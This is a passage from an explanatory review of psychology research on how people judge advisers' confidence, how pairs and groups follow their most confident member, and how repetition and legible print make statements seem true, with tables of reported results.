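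Both mistakes mattered because they showed how far a juror could rely on the witness's stated confidence, though neither settled what had happened in the crime or the accident. If a witness is "absolutely sure" about something false, a juror has less reason to rely on the other things she is absolutely sure about. A hesitant witness who makes the same mistake has already warned the juror that she might be wrong.

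MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found in a 2008 follow-up, again with two opposing witnesses, that whom people believed depended on whether a witness had been confident about the right things. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. People seem to learn to consider this match between confidence and accuracy. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used an informant's confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults also trusted informants less when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

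The courtroom studies made this unusually easy because the transcript revealed the error and readers had nothing at stake. The first experiment was also small, with about 12 students per version. Sah and colleagues therefore tested the two hypotheses with money at stake and varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right.

### Guessing people's weight

In the first of the two studies, 184 people, nearly all of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They spread their confidence over 14 ten-pound bands, then heard which band an adviser favoured and how sure he was, and could revise their answer. They knew that the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Better answers earned more tickets for a prize draw.

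Each participant got one of four versions of a fictional adviser. Confidence ratings averaged 95% for the confident versions and 30% for the hesitant ones. For the first five photographs, the adviser either gave the correct weight every time or was off by 20 to 40 pounds every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. For the last five, the advice was always correct, but participants saw neither the adviser's confidence nor the true weight.

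Sah and colleagues measured the adviser's influence in two ways. At the end, participants rated how competent, trustworthy and reliable the adviser was, among other things, which gave a credibility score. The researchers also calculated how far participants had moved towards his estimates:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The two measures gave different results.

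| Adviser in the first study | Average confidence | Right on the first five | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 95% | 100% | 4.00 |
| Hesitant and right | 30% | 100% | 3.67 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 30% | 0% | 2.84 |
| Confident and wrong | 95% | 0% | 2.23 |

The credibility scores fit the calibration hypothesis. Confidence helped an adviser who was right and hurt one who was wrong. Sah and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but if the groups were equal in size, their test statistics imply a *d* of about 0.5 for the benefit and 0.8 for the penalty.

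Accuracy mattered far more than either, with a *d* of about 1.8. The hesitant adviser who was always right understated his accuracy by 70 points, while the hesitant one who was always wrong overstated his by only 30, yet participants rated the first much higher. They seem to have cared mostly about whether the adviser was right, and less about whether his confidence matched his accuracy.

Participants moved further towards the advice of accurate advisers than inaccurate ones (a weight of advice of 0.84 against 0.54, *d* about 0.8), but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference, whether he had been right or wrong. Although they thought less of an adviser who had been confidently wrong, there was no clear sign that they followed him less than a hesitant adviser with the same record.

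It may have been reasonable for people to move more than halfway towards advisers who had got everything wrong. People were guessing weight from a face, while the advisers had seen the whole body, so the advisers' errors of 20 to 40 pounds may have been no worse than people's own.

### When finding out costs something

The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free how far off the adviser had been each time, some could pay to find out, and the rest never learned.

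| Feedback | Weight given to confident adviser | Weight given to hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

With free feedback, the difference was not statistically significant. Participants again gave the lowest credibility score to the adviser who was confident and wrong, but this time they did not mark down the one who was hesitant and right.

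Without feedback, people followed the confident adviser more closely, whether he was right or wrong, and found him more credible (3.54 against 3.20). Both differences correspond to a *d* of about 0.5. If a participant's own guess was exactly right and the adviser's was off by 30 pounds, the average level of advice-taking would make the final guess wrong by 28 pounds with the confident adviser and 18 with the hesitant one.

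These participants rated the confident adviser 3.54, well below the 4.41 that other participants gave a confident adviser they knew to be accurate, so they did not fully presume that his confidence was justified. Yet they gave his correct advice about as much weight as people who had seen proof of his accuracy.

When participants could buy feedback, the confident adviser again had more influence (*d* just under 0.5), though he had no significant advantage in credibility. Only 44% of participants bought any feedback. Those with a hesitant adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident one (*d* about 0.6). The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often participants bought feedback.

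Skipping the check may have been reasonable, since the check cost one lottery ticket, a photograph could earn at most two, and the result came too late to help with that photograph. But the pattern of purchases gives reason to doubt that people will catch overconfident advisers by themselves. If a client believes an adviser who claims 95% confidence, checking looks like a waste of money, even though the check would test that belief. Clients are therefore least likely to check the adviser whose errors would do the most damage.

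Among participants who never bought feedback, the confident adviser had about twice the influence of the hesitant one (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who bought it at least once, the two advisers had nearly equal influence (0.67 against 0.68). The feedback may not explain this difference, because participants chose whether to buy it, and those who did may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

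### Why Price and Stone's students missed it

The students in Price and Stone's experiments also saw how the stocks turned out, and they still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. The students had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own, so they may have been less attentive. Their two advisers also had identical records and differed in confidence by only 15 points instead of 65.

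The size of the gap probably matters a great deal. An adviser who really has a 95% chance of being right each time will be wrong five times in a row only about once in 3 million tries, so people don't need statistics to notice that something is off when it happens. In the simplified version of Price and Stone's experiment, an adviser who really had a 90% chance of being right about each stock would still get 18 or fewer of 24 right about 3% of the time. That result is suspicious, but only to someone who has kept a tally of both the predictions and the results.

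Feedback therefore seems to expose blatant overconfidence much more reliably than moderate overconfidence. Sah and colleagues similarly suggest that a little overconfidence may benefit advisers as long as clients don't notice it.

### What competition does to advisers

If clients reward confidence, advisers have a reason to show it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had participants sell advice to one another. Overconfidence helped advisers sell both when they competed with other sellers and when each had a customer to themselves. Advisers were overconfident in both cases, but competition made them more so.

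According to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a press report on Moore's work, buyers could see how confident each adviser was before buying, but not which weight he had chosen. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice.

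A likely reason is that an adviser with no rivals only has to sound better than no advice at all, while competing advisers each have to sound surer than the others. When they all sound sure, a buyer can learn little from their tone.

In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this tendency. This result is less encouraging than the one Sah and colleagues got with free feedback, and it suggests that a visible record may not be enough to counter that attraction when a client is choosing among several sellers.

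Some advisers probably inflate their confidence on purpose. Van Zant (2021) cites research on the harm that overconfident advice can do outside the laboratory, where clients may trade too much or pursue expensive lawsuits because their lawyers were too optimistic about winning.

### People don't mind a range

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested whether people dislike uncertainty in advice, which would put honest advisers at a disadvantage. Their 2018 paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. They separated the adviser's confidence in himself from the certainty of the advice, two things that earlier studies had tended to combine.

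According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who had to choose between two advisers chose the one whose advice included some uncertainty. Participants did not generally dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. They did dislike it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably", and they thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure".

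In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people would act on such advice. Over 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions for money, mostly about sports. In one version, they predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's forecast. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points, while others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

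In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow the forecast when it came with a range, though in some of them the difference was not statistically significant. The result held for ranges of different widths, for good and bad advice, and whether or not people knew the forecaster's record. Most of the forecasts came from a statistical model, but two studies used a human adviser.

### How the findings fit together

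Part of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared different things. Sah and colleagues compared an adviser who was 95% sure with one who was 30% sure. In the football study, the forecast without a range did not claim to be certain, and the other gave the same best guess plus a range. Unlike a statement such as "I'm not sure", the range gave participants information they could check their own predictions against. A participant who had predicted 70 points could see that his figure was far out, and Gaertig and Simmons suggest this may have persuaded him to switch.

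How people judge an unsure adviser may also depend on why they think the answer is uncertain. Rude (2023) proposed this in a conference talk to reconcile the two sets of findings. A stranger's weight is already a fact, so an adviser who is 30% sure of it seems bad at judging weights. But a good forecaster would give a wide range for the score of tomorrow's game, because nobody can know it yet.

Price and Stone's stock forecasts are harder to fit into this account, because nobody can know next month's prices either. But both advisers gave probabilities, so both admitted some uncertainty. The students were choosing between a higher and a lower probability for the same prediction, and the higher one may have looked more decisive.

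Wording can also attribute uncertainty to the world instead of the speaker. The title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) gives its main finding. “It is certain” sounds like a fact about the subject rather than a description of the speaker's state of mind.

*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Woo, 2025), describes five experiments on whether people notice if an adviser's wording suits the type of uncertainty involved. Participants gave this match only limited attention. People may respond to a phrase that sounds expert without checking whether it fits the case.

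In Woo's other experiments, when the available information was clear, people often became less confident in their own answer if an adviser agreed with it but was unsure. This happened most consistently when the adviser was an expert and the person had been much more confident than the adviser.

People also differ in how much confidence impresses them. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one. The effect disappeared when the situation seemed highly certain, so they were apparently judging whether the confidence was plausible. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, the students who most enjoyed thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thinking is not the same trait as being reflective, and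 that adviser's extra 15 points may not have looked implausible to anyone.

When an adviser makes several predictions, clients can also judge him by how much his confidence varies. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which advisers who were less confident on average could seem more expert, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This cue is partly reasonable, because an adviser has to vary his confidence to show that he can tell more likely outcomes from less likely ones. But an adviser who varied it at random could seem just as expert, at least until someone compared his predictions with the results.

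### Keeping score

The most direct remedy in these studies is to show people whether the adviser was right. When Sah and colleagues gave people this feedback immediately and for free, accuracy determined how far they followed an adviser, and confidence no longer had a significant effect.

Few clients get feedback like this. Sah and colleagues contrast weather forecasters, whose predictions anyone can check the next day, with political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are vague, depend on many conditions and take a long time to resolve. Even when outcomes are clear, a client needs many of them to judge an adviser. If an adviser claims to be 90% sure and is right 75% of the time, a client would need about 40 predictions for a roughly 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the claim is too high. A patient with one diagnosis or a couple with one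 house to sell won't have that many.

A regulator or professional body could compile advisers' track records by pooling results from many clients. Advisers would have to make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, each with a date and a probability. The track records would also have to show how often an adviser was right at each level of confidence, because a simple count of successes would have made the two advisers in Price and Stone's study look equal.

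Advisers can also volunteer their records so that clients don't have to check them. Good advisers have a reason to do this, because participants gave a confident adviser a much higher credibility score when they knew he had been right than when they had only his word. When advisers have no record to show, a client could at least ask why, and check the confident ones first.

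## Groups that follow their most confident member

Unlike a client choosing an adviser, members of a group each have their own impression and must agree on one answer. When two doctors disagree about a scan, for example, they can simply follow whoever is surer about that particular scan.

### What two people gain by sharing their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each a circle of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

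The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how sharply their answers switched from one display to the other as the contrast changed. They then compared the sensitivity of the joint answers with the predictions of four models of how partners might settle disagreements.

| What the partners use | Sensitivity of the pair | Partners of 1 and 1 | Partners of 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
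| Only their answers, with a coin flip if they disagree | (s1 + s2) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their past results, which show whom to follow | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their confidence on each trial | (s1 + s2) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and how reliable it was, separately | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar eyesight for the task did better together than their better member did alone. This ruled out the first two models, which allow no such gain.

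Two further experiments tested where the gain came from. Partners who could see each other's answers but not talk gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Partners who talked but never learned the right answer still gained. Feedback stopped people from following overconfident advisers, but these partners did not need it, probably because they wanted the same result and had no reason to exaggerate.

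### When one partner sees much worse

The formula for sharing confidence assumes that each person forms a noisy impression of the contrast and conveys its size divided by their own noise. The pair adds the two ratios, with opposite signs if the partners disagree. The sum takes the sign of the larger ratio, so the pair follows the more confident partner.

Each ratio has a noise variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The signal in the sum is proportional to s1 + s2, which gives a joint sensitivity of (s1 + s2) / √2. If s1 is the better partner, the pair does better than s1 alone only if

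(s1 + s2) / √2 > s1, or s2 > (√2 − 1) × s1 ≈ 0.41 × s1

A pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker one has more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches (1 + 0.3) / √2 ≈ 0.92, so the stronger partner would do better alone.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains the loss. A listener who hears only the ratio of the other person's impression to its noise cannot work out either value. Suppose the stronger partner has an impression of size 1 in favour of the first display, with a noise (standard deviation) of 1. The weaker partner has an impression of size 4 in favour of the second, with a noise of 3.33. Their ratios are 1 and 1.2, so the pair chooses the second display. Weighting each impression by 1/variance would have favoured the first display by 1 to 0.36.

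To test this prediction, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's display in some trials. The 11 pairs then gained no reliable benefit from working together. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner. The results fit the confidence model, but the researchers concede that the partners may have shared fuller information and used it badly.

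The model assumes that partners report their confidence honestly, but it can be extended to one who exaggerates. If the second partner multiplies his confidence by *c*, the joint sensitivity becomes (s1 + c × s2) / √(1 + c²). When both partners have a sensitivity of 1, doubling his confidence lowers the joint sensitivity only from 1.41 to 1.34, which is still better than either would do alone. If his sensitivity is 0.3, doubling his confidence lowers it from 0.92 to 0.72, and the pair reaches 1.04 only if he scales his confidence down to 30%. By this reasoning, overconfidence harms a group much less when its members are equally able than when it comes from the weakest member.

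### Taking the surer answer without any discussion

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that the effects of following the more confident partner appear even when pairs never meet. People answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat put the ratings on a common scale, so that habitually confident people's answers would not always be chosen, and paired people who had similar accuracy. For each question, he then took the more confident partner's answer.

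| Questions | Better partner | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which display has the odd patch | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Which European country is larger | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Which European country has more people | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines and shapes, most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Lines and shapes, most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
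| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

The first three tasks used questions chosen to be typical of their subject, and the more confident answer in each pair was right more often than the more accurate partner was. Adding a third person to each pair raised accuracy on the patches task to 71.9%.

For the other tasks, he deliberately included many questions that most people get wrong. In the lines and shapes tasks, which asked people to pick the longer line or the larger shape, choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on questions most people got right but lowered it by 6.7 points on questions most people got wrong. On the latter, it did worse than even the weaker partner, who scored 25.2%, and choosing the less confident answer worked best. The loss on general knowledge was smaller and not statistically significant.

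Whether following the most confident member helps overall therefore depends on the share of questions that most people get wrong. It helps if that share is below about a third at the rates for lines and shapes, or below about 56% at the rates for general knowledge.

Koriat paired the countries at random, so the country questions give an idea of how often confidence misleads when nobody has picked the questions to be tricky. Excluding questions that everyone got right, the people who were wrong were more confident than those who were right on 9 of 87 questions about area and 8 of 80 about population. Because this happened on only about one question in ten, following the more confident person is a good default for such questions.

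Because the partners were similar in accuracy, these results don't show how the rule works when one partner is much weaker. The partners had also answered independently, which probably helped. The rule gained more the less often their answers matched. When Koriat applied it to two answers the same person had given a week apart, it gained only 1.3 points over that person's average, even on the questions most people got right.

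### Why confidence follows the majority

Koriat explains both the gain and the loss with his self-consistency model. In this model, people answer a question by recalling a random sample from a largely shared pool of facts and associations. They choose the answer that most of the sample supports, and the more the sample agrees, the more confident they are.

He gives the example of choosing between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Suppose that 70% of the common associations favour Sydney, perhaps because it is bigger and more famous, and that each person thinks of five. About 84% of people will then choose Sydney, and on average 77% of their associations will agree with their choice. For the 16% who choose Canberra, the average agreement will be only 64%. If a Sydney supporter meets a Canberra supporter, the Sydney supporter will be surer in 55% of cases and the Canberra supporter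 in 8%, with a tie in the rest.

Neither person needs to know what anyone else thinks. The same arithmetic would favour the right answer if the question were whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, because most people associate Norway with Oslo. Confidence is a guide to the truth only to the extent that people's shared associations are accurate.

The data on lines and shapes fit this account. Koriat found that on 21 of the 24 questions that most people got wrong, those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly. But the model describes people who know roughly the same things. Someone who has lived in Canberra doesn't have to rely on that shared knowledge, and can be both certain and right about Australia's capital.

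Discussion may make the problem worse. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) proposed the amplification hypothesis, which holds that working together strengthens people's existing tendency towards a right or wrong answer. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026), describing his work, reports that partners keep relying on confidence even when it is misleading, so pairs do worse than individuals.

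The psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked in The Psychologist whether any cue could show in advance that the crowd was likely to be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy offered a partial answer in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others would answer, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. People who know that Australia's capital is Canberra tend to expect many others to say Sydney, while people who believe it is Sydney expect most others to agree. Canberra therefore gets more votes than the group predicts, so the method selects it even if most people answer Sydney.

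### Partners who treat each other as equals

Pairs should give less weight to the opinion of a much less skilled member, but people find this hard. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. Partners gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much they differed in skill, so the better partner listened too much and the weaker one too little. This happened even when the researchers told them about the difference or paid them for joint accuracy.

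*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equal may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. It also notes that group members tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability. However, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites a study in which pairs gained more accuracy the more their ways of expressing confidence converged. Partners of equal ability benefit from meaning the same thing by "fairly sure", but if a weaker partner learns to sound as sure as a stronger one, the pair loses its best clue about whom to follow.

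People also have trouble correcting for how someone else expresses confidence when they are only watching. In Stanciu and Fiser (2022), *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, 60 people watched two fictional players guess which side of a screen an alien was on. For each of 120 rounds, they saw both players' confidence and the right answer. They then placed 60 bets of their own, using only the players' conflicting advice.

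In one test, two players were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other understated his confidence by about 15 points. Participants should have followed the underconfident player even when he sounded up to 15 points less sure, but they slightly favoured the calibrated one. When the second player overstated his confidence by a similar amount, participants on average did not correct for this, though individuals varied widely.

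When two players were equally confident but one was right more often, however, participants favoured the more accurate player by close to the ideal amount. They seem to have learned which player was more accurate without learning what each player's confidence meant.

Participants' own confidence also depended almost entirely on the confidence of the player they followed, and hardly at all on that of the player who gave the opposite answer. Stanciu and Fiser point out that an overconfident member can therefore make the next person overconfident too.

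### How overconfident members gain status

In longer-lasting groups, a member's confidence can affect their status as well as the group's individual decisions. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) report six studies of confidence and status in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*. In one, business students ticked the historical names, events and books they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who claimed to recognise the most invented items had the highest status in their project groups at the end of the term.

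The researchers used Brunswik's lens model to find out why. Overconfident people spoke more, sounded surer and offered more answers, and others took this behaviour as a sign of competence. The students apparently believed they knew more than they did and behaved accordingly, so they could give this impression without lying. The last two studies found that wanting status made people more overconfident, so groups have less reason to trust a confident manner when members are competing for rank.

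In these groups, members had little chance to discover how able their colleagues really were. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) therefore revealed members' actual ability to their groups in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. Across three studies, group members still viewed people positively after learning that they had been overconfident.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which confident witnesses and advisers lost credibility after a mistake. Part of the explanation may be that status differs from credibility. A group can respect a colleague for taking part and keeping the work moving, and still check her figures. The advisers' errors were also blatant, while an overconfident colleague may be reasonably good at the task, just not as good as he thinks.

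In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues had participants assess potential collaborators and advisers before and after learning how well those candidates had performed. Overconfident candidates made a good impression at first, whether they stated their confidence or showed it through their manner. After learning how the candidates had performed, participants viewed those who had stated their confidence less favorably than cautious candidates, but still viewed those who had only shown it through their manner more favorably.

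This could explain much of the conflict. A mistake can contradict a witness's statement that she is "absolutely sure", but not her relaxed posture or firm voice, because she has claimed nothing specific with those. A group could hold members to their confidence by asking them to write down an answer and how sure they are, as a percentage, before the discussion begins. This would also keep their answers independent.

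### Exaggerating on purpose

Some people deliberately misstate what they know. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) used game theory to analyse two advisers competing for influence over one client. They concluded that, to gain influence, an adviser should tell the truth while the client is following him and lie while the client is ignoring him. In seven studies with 802 participants, an adviser who did this consistently won more influence than an honest one. He also did better with groups, whether they voted anonymously or talked until they agreed.

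An adviser who is being ignored can gain from lying. Suppose he and the client's favourite adviser have the same evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. If he reports it honestly, he always agrees with the favourite, and the client never has a reason to switch. If he confidently says the opposite every time, he will be right in the 30% of cases where the favourite is wrong, which is when the client is most likely to be looking for someone new. He loses little when he is wrong, because the client was already ignoring him.

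Stanciu and Fiser thought that people might watch confidence more carefully when advisers were competing. The strategic adviser's success suggests that competition alone does not make people careful enough. In the invented example, a client could expose this adviser by also keeping score of the advice not taken. If the favourite is right 70% of the time, an adviser who always contradicts the favourite is wrong 70% of the time.

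## Statements that seem true because they are easy to read or familiar

Many claims, such as a line on a screen or a half-remembered fact, come with no speaker whose track record someone could check. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether such claims seem truer just because they are easier to read.

Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white computer screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, the level expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often.

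The colours had nothing to do with geography, so any weight the students gave them was a mistake, though a small one. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, put the effect at a *d* of only 0.13. With a difference that small, a typical response to an easy-to-read statement is higher than about 55% of responses to a hard-to-read one, where 50% would mean no difference.

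### Hearing it again

Repetition has a larger effect. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate plausible statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) in sessions held weeks apart. Reber and Unkelbach give as examples the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). Later sessions mixed some of the earlier statements with new ones. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, people rated the repeated statements higher than the new ones, whether they were true or false. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

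A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49, as quoted by Silva and colleagues). The effect was smaller (*d* = 0.39) when researchers compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition.

The most complete estimate comes from Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In their *Supplementary Information*, they report an average of 0.57 before any correction. (They use Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small adjustment for sample size.)

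That average is probably too high. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a significant result, which is suspiciously many. A small study reaches significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so if journals and researchers leave out the disappointing results, the small studies that remain will exaggerate. Ye and colleagues found this pattern and corrected for it by fitting a line through the results:

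effect in a study = *a* + *b* × (standard error of the study)²

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is. Setting it to zero leaves *a*, the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. This was 0.37, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.44. So the correction reduced the average effect by about a third, but it was still clearly above zero.

The correction is rough because many of the original articles left out figures that the calculation needed, including 136 standard deviations. Different ways of filling the gaps gave answers from 0.35 to 0.44. The effect also varies a great deal around the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the spread that Ye and colleagues report implies that about one set-up in five would show no effect or a reversed one. In some of those set-ups, the researchers told people that certain statements were false.

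| Condition | Corrected effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 |
| Headlines | 0.17 |
| Opinions and similar claims | 0.47 |
| People first met the statements passively | 0.47 |
| People first met them during an unrelated task | 0.42 |
| People first rated whether they were true | 0.10 |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 |
| A cue that it was true | 0.70 |
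| A cue that it was false | −0.18 |

Repetition may have had a smaller effect on headlines because many of those studies used social-media stories without checking that they were ambiguous. Repetition does less to make a story seem true when readers can already recognise it as fake. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social-media post makes readers more careful. The studies differed in many ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

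The effect was about as strong for spoken statements as for written ones, and about as strong online as in the laboratory. It was no weaker when the repeated statement was reworded but kept its meaning. More than a week after the first exposure, the estimated effect was still 0.25. The effect did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), so repetition doesn't help people tell them apart.

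In a study by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged difficult statements, half of them true. They called the statements they had seen half an hour earlier true 58.7% of the time. A single repetition mostly sways people who are guessing and rarely turns disbelief into belief.

### How ease turns into belief

The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem true is that readers find a statement easier to process the second time they see it, and take this ease as a sign that it is true. They attribute the ease to the statement itself rather than to having seen it before.

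People can also judge a claim to be true because they remember seeing it before and reason that two sources are better than one, which is sensible if the sources are independent. But in a study by Brown and Nix that Reber and Unkelbach describe, repetition also made statements seem truer when people did not recognise them. In 1979, Bacon found that people judged statements truer if they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. A feeling of familiarity can explain that result, even for statements they had not seen and so could not remember.

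If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken when people know why a statement feels easy. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* for the 2026 meta-analysis made this point and added that people are more likely to notice the influence after very short delays. The pooled results don't show the expected dip at very short delays. The effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.33 later the same day, although the difference was not quite significant.

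The rival explanation is the *referential theory*, in which belief depends on the links between ideas in memory. A person who reads that lithium is the lightest metal activates her ideas of lithium, lightness and metals, and links them. When she reads the sentence again, the links are already there, so it fits what is in her memory and seems true. The links also make the sentence easy to process, but in this theory the ease is a by-product.

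The two theories are hard to separate because they make many of the same predictions. Both can explain why a paraphrase makes a statement seem as true as an exact repeat does. Udry and Barber add to the referential theory the condition that the repeated statements must have a consistent meaning. If two sentences connect lithium and metals in incompatible ways, reading both should not make either sentence more believable, even though the words are familiar.

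The explanations differ most clearly on how print affects belief. A brighter colour makes a sentence easier to see but adds no links between its ideas, so colour should affect belief only if ease matters by itself. The effect of colour is small, but it matters for the theory because it suggests that ease alone can affect belief.

### Whether ease deserves belief

Reber and Unkelbach's defence of ease as a sign of truth relies on most of the statements people meet being true. To support this, they argue that speakers usually say what they believe, and they cite a comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia with a professional database, which found errors in fewer than 2% of cases on both. But an encyclopedia is about the most favourable example they could have chosen, and nobody has a comparable figure for advertising or gossip.

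Repetition can mislead people even when every report is accurate. In the data behind a well-known 1978 study, stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the media covered homicide far more. A reader who judged the risks by how familiar each cause of death felt would have overestimated homicide relative to stomach cancer.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more improves a person's accuracy. This requires a source that usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes, because hearing such a source repeat a statement is some evidence that it was not a mistake the first time. The model implies that repetition should lose its effect on belief when a source mostly tells falsehoods. In a preregistered experiment with 4,947 people, the effect was much smaller when most statements were false than when most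 were true.

Ye and colleagues, however, found that the share of true statements in a study made no difference to the effect. A likely reason is that people can respond to this share only if they notice it. Someone judging obscure trivia without feedback cannot tell that 80% of it is false.

Christian Unkelbach showed in 2007 that feedback can teach people to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. He first had people judge obvious statements, such as "A day has 24 hours", and told them whether they were right. One group saw the true statements in strong colours and the false ones in faint colours, and the other saw the reverse. Both groups then judged statements too obscure for them to know, such as one about whether cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis. The first group was more inclined to believe the statements in strong colours, and the second was more inclined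 to believe the faint ones.

The training even carried over to repetition, so that people who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood judged new statements truer than repeated ones. Unkelbach concluded that people normally trust statements that are easy to process because they have learned from experience that such statements tend to be true. Reber and Unkelbach compare the reversal to reading murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the easy solution is never the right one.

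Other studies support the idea that what people infer from ease depends on their experience and on the question they are asked. Skurnik and colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed most familiar statements were false took familiarity as a sign of falsehood. *When Fluency Signals Truth* reports that the effect of ease depends on whether relying on it has worked before. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake, which suggests that people don't take ease only as a sign of truth.

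Silva and colleagues repeated Unkelbach's training and found that it had limits. In their first experiment, 45 students learned either that clear print went with falsehood or that repetition did. The students trained on print clarity came to believe faint statements slightly more. Those trained on repetition still favoured repeated statements, calling about 62% of them true in the final test, against 54% of new ones.

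In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues trained people only with colour, then varied both colour and repetition. The table shows how often the 47 participants they analysed called obscure statements true, averaged from the rates in the paper.

| What the training taught | Repeated | New | Clear print | Faint print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print goes with truth | 59% | 52% | 58% | 53% |
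| Clear print goes with falsehood | 74% | 57% | 62% | 69% |

The students in the second row had learned to distrust clear print, but repetition influenced them more than it influenced the others. Silva and colleagues think that a lifetime of hearing mostly true things repeated has made the link between repetition and truth too strong for a short lesson to undo. People have no such history with colour, which would make its effect easier to retrain. It may also help that learners can see that a sentence is pale blue, while nothing on the screen marks it as repeated. The samples were small, so a larger study is needed to establish how reliable the difference is.

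### Does clear print still make a statement seem true?

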